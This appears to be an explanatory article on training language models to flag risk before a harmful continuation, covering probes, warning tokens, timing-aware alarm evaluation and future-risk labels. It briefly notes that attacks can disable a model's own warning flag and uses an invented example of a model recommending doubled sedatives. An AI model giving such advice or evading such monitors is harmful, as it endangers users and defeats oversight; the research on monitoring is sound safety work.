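# Training language models to flag risk or uncertainty before a harmful continuation

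## What does it mean to flag a risk before the harm begins?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which can also take actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Developers train the models to avoid harmful and false answers and add filters, but some bad answers still get through. Some of these begin with a sentence or two that nobody would object to and become harmful or false only after that.

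Flagging a risk in advance means signalling trouble before the model has written anything, or while its text is still harmless, when someone can still prevent the harm. The flag may be a special symbol read only by software, a stated doubt, a refusal or a question. Training a model to give this early warning is harder than training it to recognise a bad answer that has already been written, because the text does not yet contain anything bad.

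### How a model writes

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in the user's request and the part of the response written so far, the prefix, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The program then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and starts again. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, a study of early risk prediction, write the step as

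*y*ₜ ~ *p*( · | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the request and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, and ordinary generation cannot delete it, so one unlucky sample can shift everything that follows. Repetition is an extreme case. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, cite earlier work in which a sentence became more likely to recur the more often it had appeared in the text. They study responses that get stuck in such a loop until the model reaches its length limit.

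Because a language model samples each token randomly, the same prefix can lead to a harmless or a harmful response. A prefix's future-risk score is the probability that continuing from it ends in a harmful response. Researchers can estimate this score by letting the model finish the response many times from the same point, called rollouts, and counting how many are harmful.

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can compute information about later tokens in advance. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that the model picks out possible rhyme words before it writes a line of verse, then writes the line to lead to one of them. Signs that a response will be harmful can also appear early. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal state just after the first token of the response to predict whether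 the finished response would be harmful. In nine of ten test settings, it had the best F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms), ahead of text classifiers given the first ten tokens.

### One response at four points

In an invented example, a man asks whether a sleeping tablet from the pharmacy would help his elderly mother, who takes a prescribed sedative but still sleeps badly. The model answers, "Broken sleep is common at her age. A fixed bedtime and no coffee after noon often help. She can also take two of the tablets with her usual sedative. Repeat this every night for a fortnight." The last two sentences are harmful because taking two sedatives together can slow breathing dangerously.

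*After the request*, a flag can still prevent all of it, and cheaply. The model could ask which sedative she takes, or send the man to a pharmacist. But the evidence is at its thinnest here. The request is an ordinary one, and most answers to it would be fine. Even an openly harmful request is a poor guide to the response, since one model refuses where another complies. Wang and colleagues put HarmEval, a set of questions meant to draw out harmful answers, to two models. Their accuracy and F1 figures work out to one harmful response among 94 test cases for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and at least 34 among 86 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. (One of the nine wins for their classifier therefore rests on a single harmful response.)

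After the harmless opening, the model has written two sentences and no harm has occurred. Software that receives a flag at this point can stop the response, steer it, or discard it and sample another. The wording doesn't reveal the problem, so the warning has to come from the request and the model's internal state. If 15 of 100 rollouts from this point recommended the tablets, the future-risk score would be about 0.15. Someone must decide beforehand whether a score that high is above the threshold for raising a flag.

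*At the onset*, the model writes "She", the first token of the harmful part. Only a reader who knows the ending can tell that the harmful part starts here, because "She can also" might have continued with "ask her pharmacist". An alarm raised before this token is early warning, and one raised at or after it is failure detection. Detection is still useful because it may cut the answer off before the dose or before "every night". But if the words appear on the screen as the model produces them, the man may already have read part of the advice.

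A check *at the end* can use the whole text. It can prevent the harm only if the operator, the company running the product, holds the response back until the check is done, which makes every user wait for every answer. Otherwise, the response can only be corrected afterward. With an agent, even a correction may be impossible because the agent has already acted, for example by sending an email.

De Negri and colleagues draw the line at the onset too, because only an earlier warning leaves time to intervene before the model produces any of the failure. For agents, flagging early also matters because half-finished work can be worse than none. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its models should behave, compares this to surgery. A surgeon with doubts should decline the operation rather than stop halfway through, and Anthropic likewise wants Claude to raise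 concerns before it takes on a task.

### The forms of flag

Flags differ in who has to do something about them.

| Form | What the model produces | What the user has to do | What the operator has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning token | A special vocabulary item, normally hidden from the user | Nothing | Software that reads the token's probability, a threshold, and a rule for what happens next |
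| Written check | A short assessment of the request or the draft, often in the chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) | Wait | Extra computing, and a way of acting on a bad verdict |
| Refusal | A statement that it will not help | Rephrase, or go elsewhere | A policy on what to refuse |
| Abstention | An admission that it does not know | Find the answer elsewhere | Acceptance that some questions go unanswered |
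| Question | A request for a missing fact | Reply | A setting in which someone is there to reply |
| Confirmation request | A description of the action it is about to take | Read it and decide | A means of holding the action until approval |

A warning token disturbs the user least, but it is useless without the mechanism in the last column. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) assume in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* that the provider can inspect the token's probability and filter the token out before the text reaches the user. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can ignore the token.

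Questions and confirmation requests make work for the user. In its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI (2025) weighs the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list the ones in New York State and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. If a user wants old newsletters and promotional emails cleared out, the model should show them the list before unsubscribing from anything, since mistakes there are hard to undo. OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything out of habit, and then the flag no longer protects them.

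A model that flags everything has not solved the problem, because refusing a harmless request is also a mistake, known as over-refusal. Anthropic considers it a fault when Claude turns down a reasonable request because of unlikely harms, or asks more questions than a simple task needs.

### Harm and error

A flag can warn that a response may hurt someone or that it may be wrong. In the sedative case, the two risks coincide because the mistake makes the advice dangerous, but often only one is present.

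A model's uncertainty about a response doesn't determine whether the response is harmful. Suppose a user asks for a letter in which a fake bank official talks a pensioner into reading out her card number. A capable model can write this harmful letter fluently, assigning high probability to nearly every token, and the letter contains no facts for it to be unsure of. If a user instead asks for a poem about a forest walk in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, the model is unsure of the count, but the poem is harmless. OpenAI uses this poem as an example, and recommends that the model deliver it and suggest that the user check the count.

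The Model Spec therefore prescribes different responses to different risks. If the model may have misread the goal, it should ask. If it may make a mistake in carrying out the task, it should express uncertainty, and do so more plainly when a mistake would be more serious. If the instruction itself is harmful, the model should refuse or give a safer partial answer in certain categories. For factual questions, OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking doesn't help with the bank letter, because more confidence would only make the fraud more convincing.

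In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal state after it had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. On a mix of malicious and benign requests, the classifier was confident about 83% of them, and in over 90% of those cases it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse. The same method failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May's explanation is that predicting this requires knowledge the model lacks. Unlike a refusal, a wrong answer depends on facts outside the model. If so, advice that is harmful because it is mistaken, like the advice about the tablets, should be the hardest to flag, since the model lacks the fact it would need to give the warning.

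Low confidence also doesn't warn of every kind of failure. De Negri and colleagues point out that a model caught in a repetition loop is more confident about its next token than usual.

### How training and scoring work

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a model that already writes fluent text and train it further on example requests paired with the desired responses. To teach flagging, they include the flag in the examples.

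*Cross-entropy loss* is the usual measure of how far the model is from reproducing an example. For each token in the example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the next token, it is the sum of *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)) over all tokens *i*, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Developers use it to limit how much training changes a model. Xhonneux and colleagues, for example, use cross-entropy to raise the probability of their warning token in harmful responses and KL divergence to keep the rest of the model's writing close to the original's.

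In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, and a person, a program or another model grades them. Training then makes the well-graded responses more likely, so nobody has to write out the ideal answer. But the grade typically arrives after the response is finished, and a single grade for several hundred tokens gives little guidance about where the flag should have appeared.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally at each token. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training a probe doesn't change the model. It also takes little data, and Ashok and May often needed fewer than a thousand examples.

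*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of all the prefixes given a 30% risk, about 30% should end in harm. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 for none, so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. Suppose 10 responses in 100 are harmful. A model that puts the risk at 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm, and its Brier score is 0.09. Another model puts the risk at 80% for ten responses, eight of them harmful, and at about 2% for the other ninety, two of them harmful. It is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.036.

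Researchers also use "calibrating" to mean choosing an alarm's threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues count a response as flagged once the warning token's probability passes 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model. These thresholds may separate harmful from harmless responses well, but a token probability of 0.001 does not mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm.

### The model's own flag and the outside alarm

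All the flags in the table come from the model writing the text. Operators can also use a guardrail, a separate model that judges another model's inputs, outputs or actions. Probes fall in between because they use the writing model's activations but produce the flag themselves.

A warning token that the model writes becomes part of the prefix, as Xhonneux and colleagues stress, so it can influence the tokens after it. An alarm from a separate guardrail has no effect until the operator's software acts on it. However, an attack that corrupts the writing model may also disable its flag, while a separate guardrail has different weaknesses. Xhonneux and colleagues see this as a reason to use both.

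Much of the best evidence on early warning comes from probes and guardrails. It is relevant to self-flagging because any alarm raised before the onset can draw only on the request, the prefix and whatever the model has computed from them. If a simple probe can forecast the ending from these, the model already contains information that training could teach it to report. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a better method might have found it. De Negri and colleagues partly tested this by retraining the layers beneath their probes, which can make a signal easier to read but cannot add information that the text so far does not contain. On Mistral-7B, one of their three models, the alarms still came mostly after the loop had begun, and they conclude that the signal in that model may be weak or absent until then. A Mistral model trained to flag its own loops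 would probably run into the same limit. A probe's success is less certain to carry over to self-flagging, because the model may not write out a signal at the right moment even if a probe can read it, and training the model to do so also changes the activations in which the probe found the signal.

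## How early can a coming failure be detected?

On Mistral, probes separated responses with repetition loops from healthy ones almost perfectly, but most of their alarms came after the loop had begun. The usual scores for an alarm don't depend on when it goes off. De Negri and colleagues designed an evaluation method called PREWARN to measure the timing, but have tried it only on repetition loops. For harmful text, the evidence comes from other experiments, which test how much can be learned from a model's internal state while the response is still harmless.

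### Scoring an alarm by when it goes off

In PREWARN, a monitor gives every token of a response a score between 0 and 1, using only what is available when the model writes that token. It flags a token if the score reaches the threshold, and the first flagged token is the response's first alarm. Besides failure detection and early warning, a monitor can do *response classification*, which means giving a single verdict on the finished response. For early warning, De Negri and colleagues look at the 256 tokens (a little under 200 words) before the onset, which they call the warning window.

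Researchers usually evaluate monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A response has many token scores, and the common practice is to use the highest as the score for the whole response, regardless of where that token appears.

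Suppose three monitors watch the same 1,000-token response, which starts to loop at token 600. Each has a threshold of 0.8.

| Monitor | First alarm | Distance from the onset | Highest score in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Token 350 | 250 tokens before | 0.95 |
| B | Token 590 | 10 tokens before | 0.95 |
| C | Token 900 | 300 tokens after | 0.95 |

If no healthy response scores above 0.6, all three monitors rank this response above every healthy one. If they do the same for the other failed responses, each has an AUROC of 1. But only monitor A leaves much time to act. The model has already written 300 tokens of the loop when monitor C goes off.

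De Negri and colleagues showed that real scores can differ this much too. They altered their probes' token scores in two ways, keeping only the highest score in each response in one version and shuffling the scores among the response's tokens in the other. Neither change affects the highest score, so the AUROC stayed the same. The share of first alarms that came before the onset was 1–2% in one version and 95–96% in the other. They also tried a rule that goes off only when a response hits the length limit, which is too late to warn of anything. Its AUROC was still about 0.999 on all three models, because every looping response runs to the limit and very few healthy ones do.

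A widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had the same problem. In an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues (2024), which De Negri and colleagues cite, the alarm's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before doctors had begun to test or treat for it. The alarm seems to have been reacting partly to signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

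PREWARN also fixes the threshold in advance. The operator chooses a false-alarm budget β, the largest acceptable share of healthy responses that set off an alarm, and then takes the lowest threshold that keeps within it on a set of validation responses:

τ*(β) = min { τ : share of healthy validation responses with an alarm at threshold τ ≤ β }.

With 1,000 healthy validation responses and a false-alarm limit of 5%, up to 50 may raise an alarm. If the responses are ranked from high to low by their highest score, the threshold goes just above the 51st. It stays fixed during the test, as it would in use. For harmful text, where a miss can be worse than a false alarm, De Negri and colleagues suggest that an operator might limit the share of missed failures instead.

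With the threshold fixed, they report four main measures:

- The *detection rate* is the share of failed responses that raise any alarm, early or late.
- The *early-warning rate* is the share of those alarms that first go off before the onset.
- The *lead* is the median distance in tokens between the first alarm and the onset.
- *Warning coverage* is the share of tokens in the 256-token warning window that the monitor flags.

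Some of these measures are easy to inflate. A monitor that flags nearly everything has high warning coverage, so De Negri and colleagues compare coverage with the share of tokens flagged before the window. A random alarm also has a fair chance of going off early if a response runs for a long time before it fails, so they compare the early-warning rate with that of random alarms set to the same budget.

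Published evaluations of harm monitors often use a looser standard for timing. The evaluation of StreamGuard, a forecaster of harmful text, counts an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so an alarm halfway through that sentence scores as well as one before it.

### How much notice the probes gave of repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues used three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and following instructions, and responses were limited to 4,096 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that hit the limit, decided whether they had looped and quoted the text where the loop began. Human reviewers who checked the test responses nearly always agreed that a response had looped, and they kept Claude's starting point for the loop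 in 74% to 92% of cases. In the main test set, 3.2% of Apertus's responses looped, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before anything has repeated. This definition is strict because placing the onset where a reader would first notice the repetition would make every alarm look earlier.

For each model, they trained linear probes to output 1 on every token starting 256 tokens before the onset, and 0 on all other tokens. The table gives the results for the "frozen" probes, which read the model's activations as they are. The percentages are early-warning rates, and the distances are for the median first alarm.

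| Model | Random alarms, 5% budget | Probe, 5% budget | Probe, 1% budget | Probe, 5% budget, new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 25% | 66%, 172 tokens before | 43%, 38 after | 46%, 33 after |
| Llama | 34% | 59%, 137 before | 18%, 250 after | 20%, 83 after |
| Mistral | 17% | 26%, 108 after | 8%, 300 after | 12%, about 270 after |

At a 5% budget, the probes on Apertus and Llama raised their first alarm a median of 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. This range includes the adapted probes, for which De Negri and colleagues also trained small sets of extra weights in the layers below. The frozen probes flagged about three times as large a share of tokens inside the warning window as before it, which suggests that they picked up something about the approaching loop. On Mistral, the detection rate was 0.99, but the probes flagged no larger a share of tokens inside the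 warning window than before it.

The adapted probes flagged far more of the warning window. At the same layer on Apertus, coverage rose from 19% to 52%. The early-warning rate rose only from 66% to 70%, because most of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. An adapted probe also needs a second pass through the altered layers, because the model that writes the response has to stay unchanged.

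Early warning also brings false alarms. On Apertus, the frozen probe warned early of about 76 of the 116 loops in the main test set, but it also raised an alarm on roughly 200 of some 3,500 healthy responses. An operator who stopped every response at its first alarm would have interrupted more than two healthy responses for each loop prevented. Cutting the false-alarm budget to 1% removes most of these false alarms, but then the median alarm comes after the loop has started on all three models.

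The last column of the table covers competitive programming and medical questions from two sources that De Negri and colleagues kept out of training. The probes on Llama and Mistral still raised an alarm on nearly every loop, but usually too late. Part of the reason may be that the threshold, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, was too high for these prompts, where only about 0.3% of healthy responses set off an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught more loops early, but an operator can't know how much to lower it without labelled examples of the new prompts. The adapted probes did better overall, but their results varied. On Apertus they raised an alarm before almost all of the 24 loops. On Llama one of them did so before 95% of the loops in programming answers and 2% of those in medical answers.

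Some of the probes' early warning may also just reflect the length of the response. On Apertus and Llama, a loop usually starts later than the point where a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flagged more tokens in healthy responses too as these grew longer. Simpler signals did worse, however. De Negri and colleagues tried formulas based on repetition in the text and on the model's confidence in its next token, and none gave early warning much more often than random alarms.

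These figures are for loops, so they don't show how early a monitor could catch harmful content. A loop is sustained by its own text and always runs to the limit. A response may become harmful because the model chooses to comply in its first few words, or because of a single wrong fact in the middle. The onset of harm is also harder to locate, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. De Negri and colleagues leave harmful text to future work. The method does carry over, as does the warning that a high AUROC is no evidence of an early alarm.

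### What the model's state reveals at the start

Ashok and May made their forecasts before the model had written anything, which is the earliest a warning can come. Their linear probes used activations from the 18th of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt.

Ashok and May give the example of a multiple-choice question about whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it. The model had to write an explanation before choosing. The explanation began "Osteoclasts are cells that", which fits either option, so a reader could not tell which one the model would pick until several words later. Ashok and May asked whether the model's state already contained the choice. Across 27 classification datasets, they let a system skip the explanation whenever the probe predicted the final answer with high confidence. This reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more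 than 1.4%.

Much depends on the words "whenever the probe was confident". Ashok and May used a method called conformal prediction. On a separate set of examples, they looked for the lowest confidence level above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. Below that level the probe makes no prediction and the model writes its answer as usual. The resulting alarm is reliable when it speaks up but may seldom do so. How often it did varied greatly with the behaviour:

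| What the probe forecast | Share of cases with a confident forecast |
|---|---|
| Whether the model would refuse, on a mix of malicious and benign requests | 83% |
| Whether it would decline to answer, on two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions | 44% and 15% |
| Whether it would break a required data format (JSON) | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Whether its answer would have low confidence | Typically about 4% |

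The refusal figure is the most relevant to harm, but it comes from an easy setting. Ashok and May had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether the model had classified the request as malicious. It didn't have to predict when an answer that began well would become harmful.

Signs of a coming failure appear late in the prompt. Probes on the first quarter of a question's tokens did little better than chance, and accuracy rose sharply at the last few tokens. The early probes were no less confident than the later ones, so their warnings would be unreliable. In a comparison of models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes were more accurate on the larger models.

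Forecasts were also less accurate for longer outputs, though the correlation was weak, at about −0.06. The direction makes sense because each token is sampled randomly and can change the ending, and a forecast made from the prompt can't include the results of that sampling. Such a forecast should therefore be least reliable when the harmful passage comes late in a long answer. It also gives only one verdict for the whole response, so it can't show when the harm will begin.

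ForeSight, a classifier by Wang and colleagues, predicts harm after the model has generated one token. They had three other models judge each finished response and kept only the responses on which all three agreed. To find the activations most useful for predicting harm, they trained a linear classifier on each layer with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They then averaged activations that rise and fall together and passed the averages to a small neural network. On one benchmark with Llama, this reduced the number of values from 92,160 to 648 and raised both accuracy and F1 by about five points compared with using all the values.

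Waiting for the first token seems to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues' classifier was less accurate when they applied it to the model's state just before that token, when the model had read only the prompt. They conclude that the first token adds information. That is plausible, since a response that opens with an apology is likely to end differently from one that opens with "Sure", and before the model samples the token, its state can contain only the probability of each opening. But they had trained the classifier on states after the first token and did not retrain it for the earlier state, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from that mismatch.

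ForeSight's forecasts transfer poorly to new kinds of request. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset, its F1 averaged 73 on Llama and 77 on Qwen. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, the averages fell to 52 and 63. The other methods they trained did even worse. These F1 scores are averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, so random guessing would score just under 50 on the Llama data. A classifier that beats guessing by so little is a weak safeguard against requests its developers didn't anticipate.

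One reason is probably that the classifier was reacting to the request, since many of its false alarms were safe replies to sensitive requests. It missed harmful answers that contained disclaimers, and ones where the user had disguised the purpose of the request. The main results also leave out the hardest cases, because Wang and colleagues excluded the roughly one quarter of Llama's responses on which the three judges disagreed. On those responses, ForeSight's score still tended to rise with the number of judges who saw harm, but the average rank correlation was only 0.34.

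Wang and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects what the model writes next. They shifted the model's state after the first token away from the direction that ForeSight associates with harm, and the share of harmful responses fell from 79% to 70%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74%, so about half of the effect was not specific to the signal. In a smaller trial, they took 25 harmful answers from Llama and redrew the first token when its score was high. Seventeen of the new answers were safe. They did not compare this with redrawing the token at random, which would also have made some of the answers safe, and they call the trial preliminary.

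Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which provides another place to look for signs of a coming failure. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a linear probe on activations from the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be unsafe. The probe clearly outperformed people, language models and text classifiers that relied on the written reasoning, which was often misleading. It also worked well on early parts of the reasoning.

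### After a harmless opening

None of these experiments covers the second point in the sedative example, where the model has written two good sentences and is about to recommend the tablets. That case is hard to study with existing data. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, notes that most unsafe responses in public datasets turn harmful near the start. A monitor can do well on them by reacting to the request, without having to process a long harmless opening.

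The team therefore built its own test set, SingStreamBench. Some of its responses begin with harmless background or answers to harmless questions and then become unsafe, while others stay harmless throughout. To find where the harm began, a judge model read each response one sentence at a time, along with everything before that sentence, and stopped at the first sentence that made the text so far unsafe. People then checked a core set of 210 examples.

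SingProbe is a small classifier that uses activations from three layers of the writing model and updates its scores at every token. Because it reuses activations the model has already computed, it slows generation by less than 0.5% per token. The team has released versions for 29 open models. Other streaming monitors also score a response as the model writes it and can stop it midway, but the team also asked whether SingProbe's score helps predict text the model has not yet written.

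The test used 500 pairs of a request and the harmless opening of a response. In 350 of them the original response had later turned unsafe, and in 150 it had not. SingProbe scored each opening at its last token. The model, Ling-3.0-flash, then finished each response eight times, and a separate guardrail model judged each of the 4,000 endings. These judgments give a direct estimate of the future-risk score to compare with the probe's score.

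Overall, 12% of the endings were unsafe. The rate was about 2% for the openings with the lowest SingProbe scores and rose with the score to 43% in the highest group. All the openings were annotated as harmless, so the probe was not simply detecting harm already present in them. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's state partway through a harmless text contains information about how the text will end.

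It is limited as an alarm, though, because even in the highest group more than half of the endings were safe. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the signal comes from the opening. The 500 pairs mixed dangerous requests with ordinary ones, so a score that tracked only the danger of the request would probably also have risen with the unsafe rate. Comparing SingProbe with a score taken from the request alone would help settle this, but the team did not make this comparison.

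A follow-up experiment partly holds the request constant. The team picked 16 pairs from which the model had produced both safe and unsafe endings, and sampled 24 continuations of 64 tokens from each. They scored these 384 branches at their last token and finished each one eight times. Discarding the half with the highest scores lowered the share of unsafe endings from about 76% to 53%. Even someone who knew in advance how every branch would end could not have lowered it further by discarding the same number. However, harm can begin within 64 tokens, so some of the high scores may reflect harm already in the text rather than harm still to come.

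The result is more striking because the team did not train SingProbe to forecast. Its training gives little weight to the harmless opening of a harmful response and pushes down the scores of similar openings in harmless responses. The team's main test of timing also treats every token before the onset of harm as one that should score low, so it counts an early high score as a mistake, although an operator seeking early warning would want one.

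### Can the model report what a probe can read?

In all of these experiments a separate classifier read the signal. A model that flags its own risks also has to turn the signal into a word or a token.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the word. They counted a failure only if the model missed the word in all 21 attempts, which happened for 15–29% of the English words. Several numerical signals computed from the model distinguished failures from successes, and two did so before the model had written anything. The models' stated confidence distinguished them no better than chance. For example, when asked for the word for a country acting without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times instead of "unilateralism". It gave the same answer when offered the option of saying that the word was on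 the tip of its tongue. Xia and colleagues advise anyone who needs to know when a name is unreliable to rely on measurements of the model rather than on what it reports.

Sometimes the signal is present in the model's output scores and is lost only when the program converts them into a word. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES to every question in a test of validity, and so was right half the time. Yet the gap between its YES and NO scores ranked valid cases above invalid ones well, at 0.887. Reading that gap requires no probe or training. This favours a warning token whose probability the operator reads directly, as Xhonneux and colleagues propose, over a warning the model must write out. The token's probability can rise on risky text even if the model never writes it.

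A model's own answers can also predict its behaviour better than probes do. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which ingredients it would leave out of a dish. Its answers matched its behaviour 87.8% of the time, better than any probe in the study. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 65.0%. So when a probe fails, the model may still report what the probe could not find.

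A fair test of self-reporting has to compare what a model says about itself with what it does. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) compares a model's prediction of whether it would refuse a request with its response to the same request in a fresh conversation. But a model could often pass such a test by describing how chatbots behave in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' statements about themselves described other models about as well as they described the model making them. A flag based on such general knowledge would be right about requests that every model refuses but would fail where models differ, as Llama and Qwen did in how often they gave harmful answers on HarmEval.

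These studies mostly question models that haven't been trained to report their own states. The models' failures show that asking for a warning isn't a reliable way to get one, but they don't rule out training a model to give one. If a probe can find the signal with a weighted sum, further training could plausibly connect the same signal to a warning token. The developer would then have to decide how probable that token should be after a harmless opening from which 43% of the endings are unsafe.

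## What should the training target be before anything has gone wrong?

The openings that led to unsafe endings 43% of the time contained nothing harmful, so an annotator would have nothing to mark. But supervised training needs a target for every prefix it uses. The developer has to get that target from how the response continued or from the ways it could have continued.

### Three labels for the same text

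The table gives the training target for four prefixes of the answer about the sleeping tablets under three labelling methods, to show how much the choice of method matters. The rollout counts are invented.

| Text so far | Final label, copied back | Boundary label | Future-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Broken" | 1 | 0 | 0.06 (1 of 16 rollouts harmful) |
| Both harmless sentences | 1 | 0 | 0.13 (2 of 16) |
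| The same, then "She can also take two of the tablets" | 1 | 0 | 0.81 (13 of 16) |
| The same, then "with her usual sedative" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 (16 of 16) |

The simplest method is to copy the final label back to every earlier token. This answer ended badly, so even "Broken" gets a 1. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object in *Predict, Don't React* that such labels mark ordinary openings like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response.

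A boundary label is 0 until the text itself is unsafe and 1 from then on. Here the boundary falls on "sedative", because "two of the tablets" could still have continued with "but only if her pharmacist agrees". The onset, "She", came eleven words earlier. A monitor that reproduced these boundary labels perfectly would never give an early warning.

The future-risk score reaches 0.81 while the wording is still harmless. Just before "She", however, it is only 0.13, since 14 of the 16 rollouts from that point gave acceptable advice. This low label is correct, because harm was unlikely until an unlucky draw. An alarm there would need a threshold below 0.13, and about seven in eight alarms at that score would be false. In the letter from the fake bank official, by contrast, nearly every ending is harmful once the model has written "Dear Mrs Ellis, I am writing from your bank's fraud team", and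 the score is close to 1 well before the request for a card number. So this target supports early warning mainly where a harmful ending is already likely.

### Deriving the future-risk score

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, set out the score as an expectation. Let *x* be the request and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ the prefix. The model draws the rest of the response, *R*, at random. A judge *J*, usually another model, then gives the finished response a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it is not. The future-risk score is

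*C* = P( *J* = 1 | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ ) = Σ p( *R* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ ) · *J*(*R*) = E[ *J*(*R*) ],

where the sum runs over every possible ending. The probability equals the expectation because *J* is always 0 or 1, and the average of zeros and ones is the share of ones. Nobody can add up all the possible endings, so developers sample *N* of them and average the verdicts:

*Ĉ* = ( *J*(*R*₁) + … + *J*(*R*ₙ) ) / *N*.

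One harmful rollout in 16 gives an estimate of 0.06, and 13 in 16 gives 0.81. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about √( *Ĉ*(1 − *Ĉ*)/*N* ). For 13 in 16 that is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 16), or about 0.10, so the true risk could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. For 1 in 16 it is about 0.06, as large as the estimate itself. A prefix with a true risk of 2% would produce at least one harmful rollout in 16 more than a quarter of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

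The definition also limits how the score can move, because the score before a token equals the average of the scores after each possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, it could jump from 0.13 to 0.81 only because the model wrote words that were improbable at that point.

### Copied labels as single rollouts

Copied labels are better than the table makes them look. Suppose a prefix ends in harm with probability *C*, and a classifier predicts *v*. If the training labels are the final outcomes, the average cross-entropy loss on that prefix is

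−*C* log *v* − (1 − *C*) log(1 − *v*).

Its derivative is zero when *v* = *C*, so the classifier does best by predicting the future-risk score. If 16 training responses begin with "Broken" and one of them turns out harmful, the label is 1 once and 0 fifteen times, so the best prediction is about 0.06. A copied label is in effect a very noisy estimate from one rollout, but the noise averages out over enough data.

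Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used this idea several years before the work on streaming guardrails. Their field was controlled text generation, which means getting a model to write text with a chosen property, such as formality. They trained a classifier on prefixes, pairing each one with a label for whether the finished text had the property. To write the next token, they multiplied the model's probability for each candidate by the classifier's probability that the finished text would have property *a*:

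p( next token | prefix, *a* ) ∝ P( *a* | prefix + next token ) · p( next token | prefix ).

In one test, the model was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to complete the couplet in rhyme and iambic pentameter. With separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, 44% of the completions met all three conditions, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and none for the original GPT-2 model. In one example, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. The model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. The classifiers had learned to forecast from single outcomes, although their training text contained almost no correct couplets.

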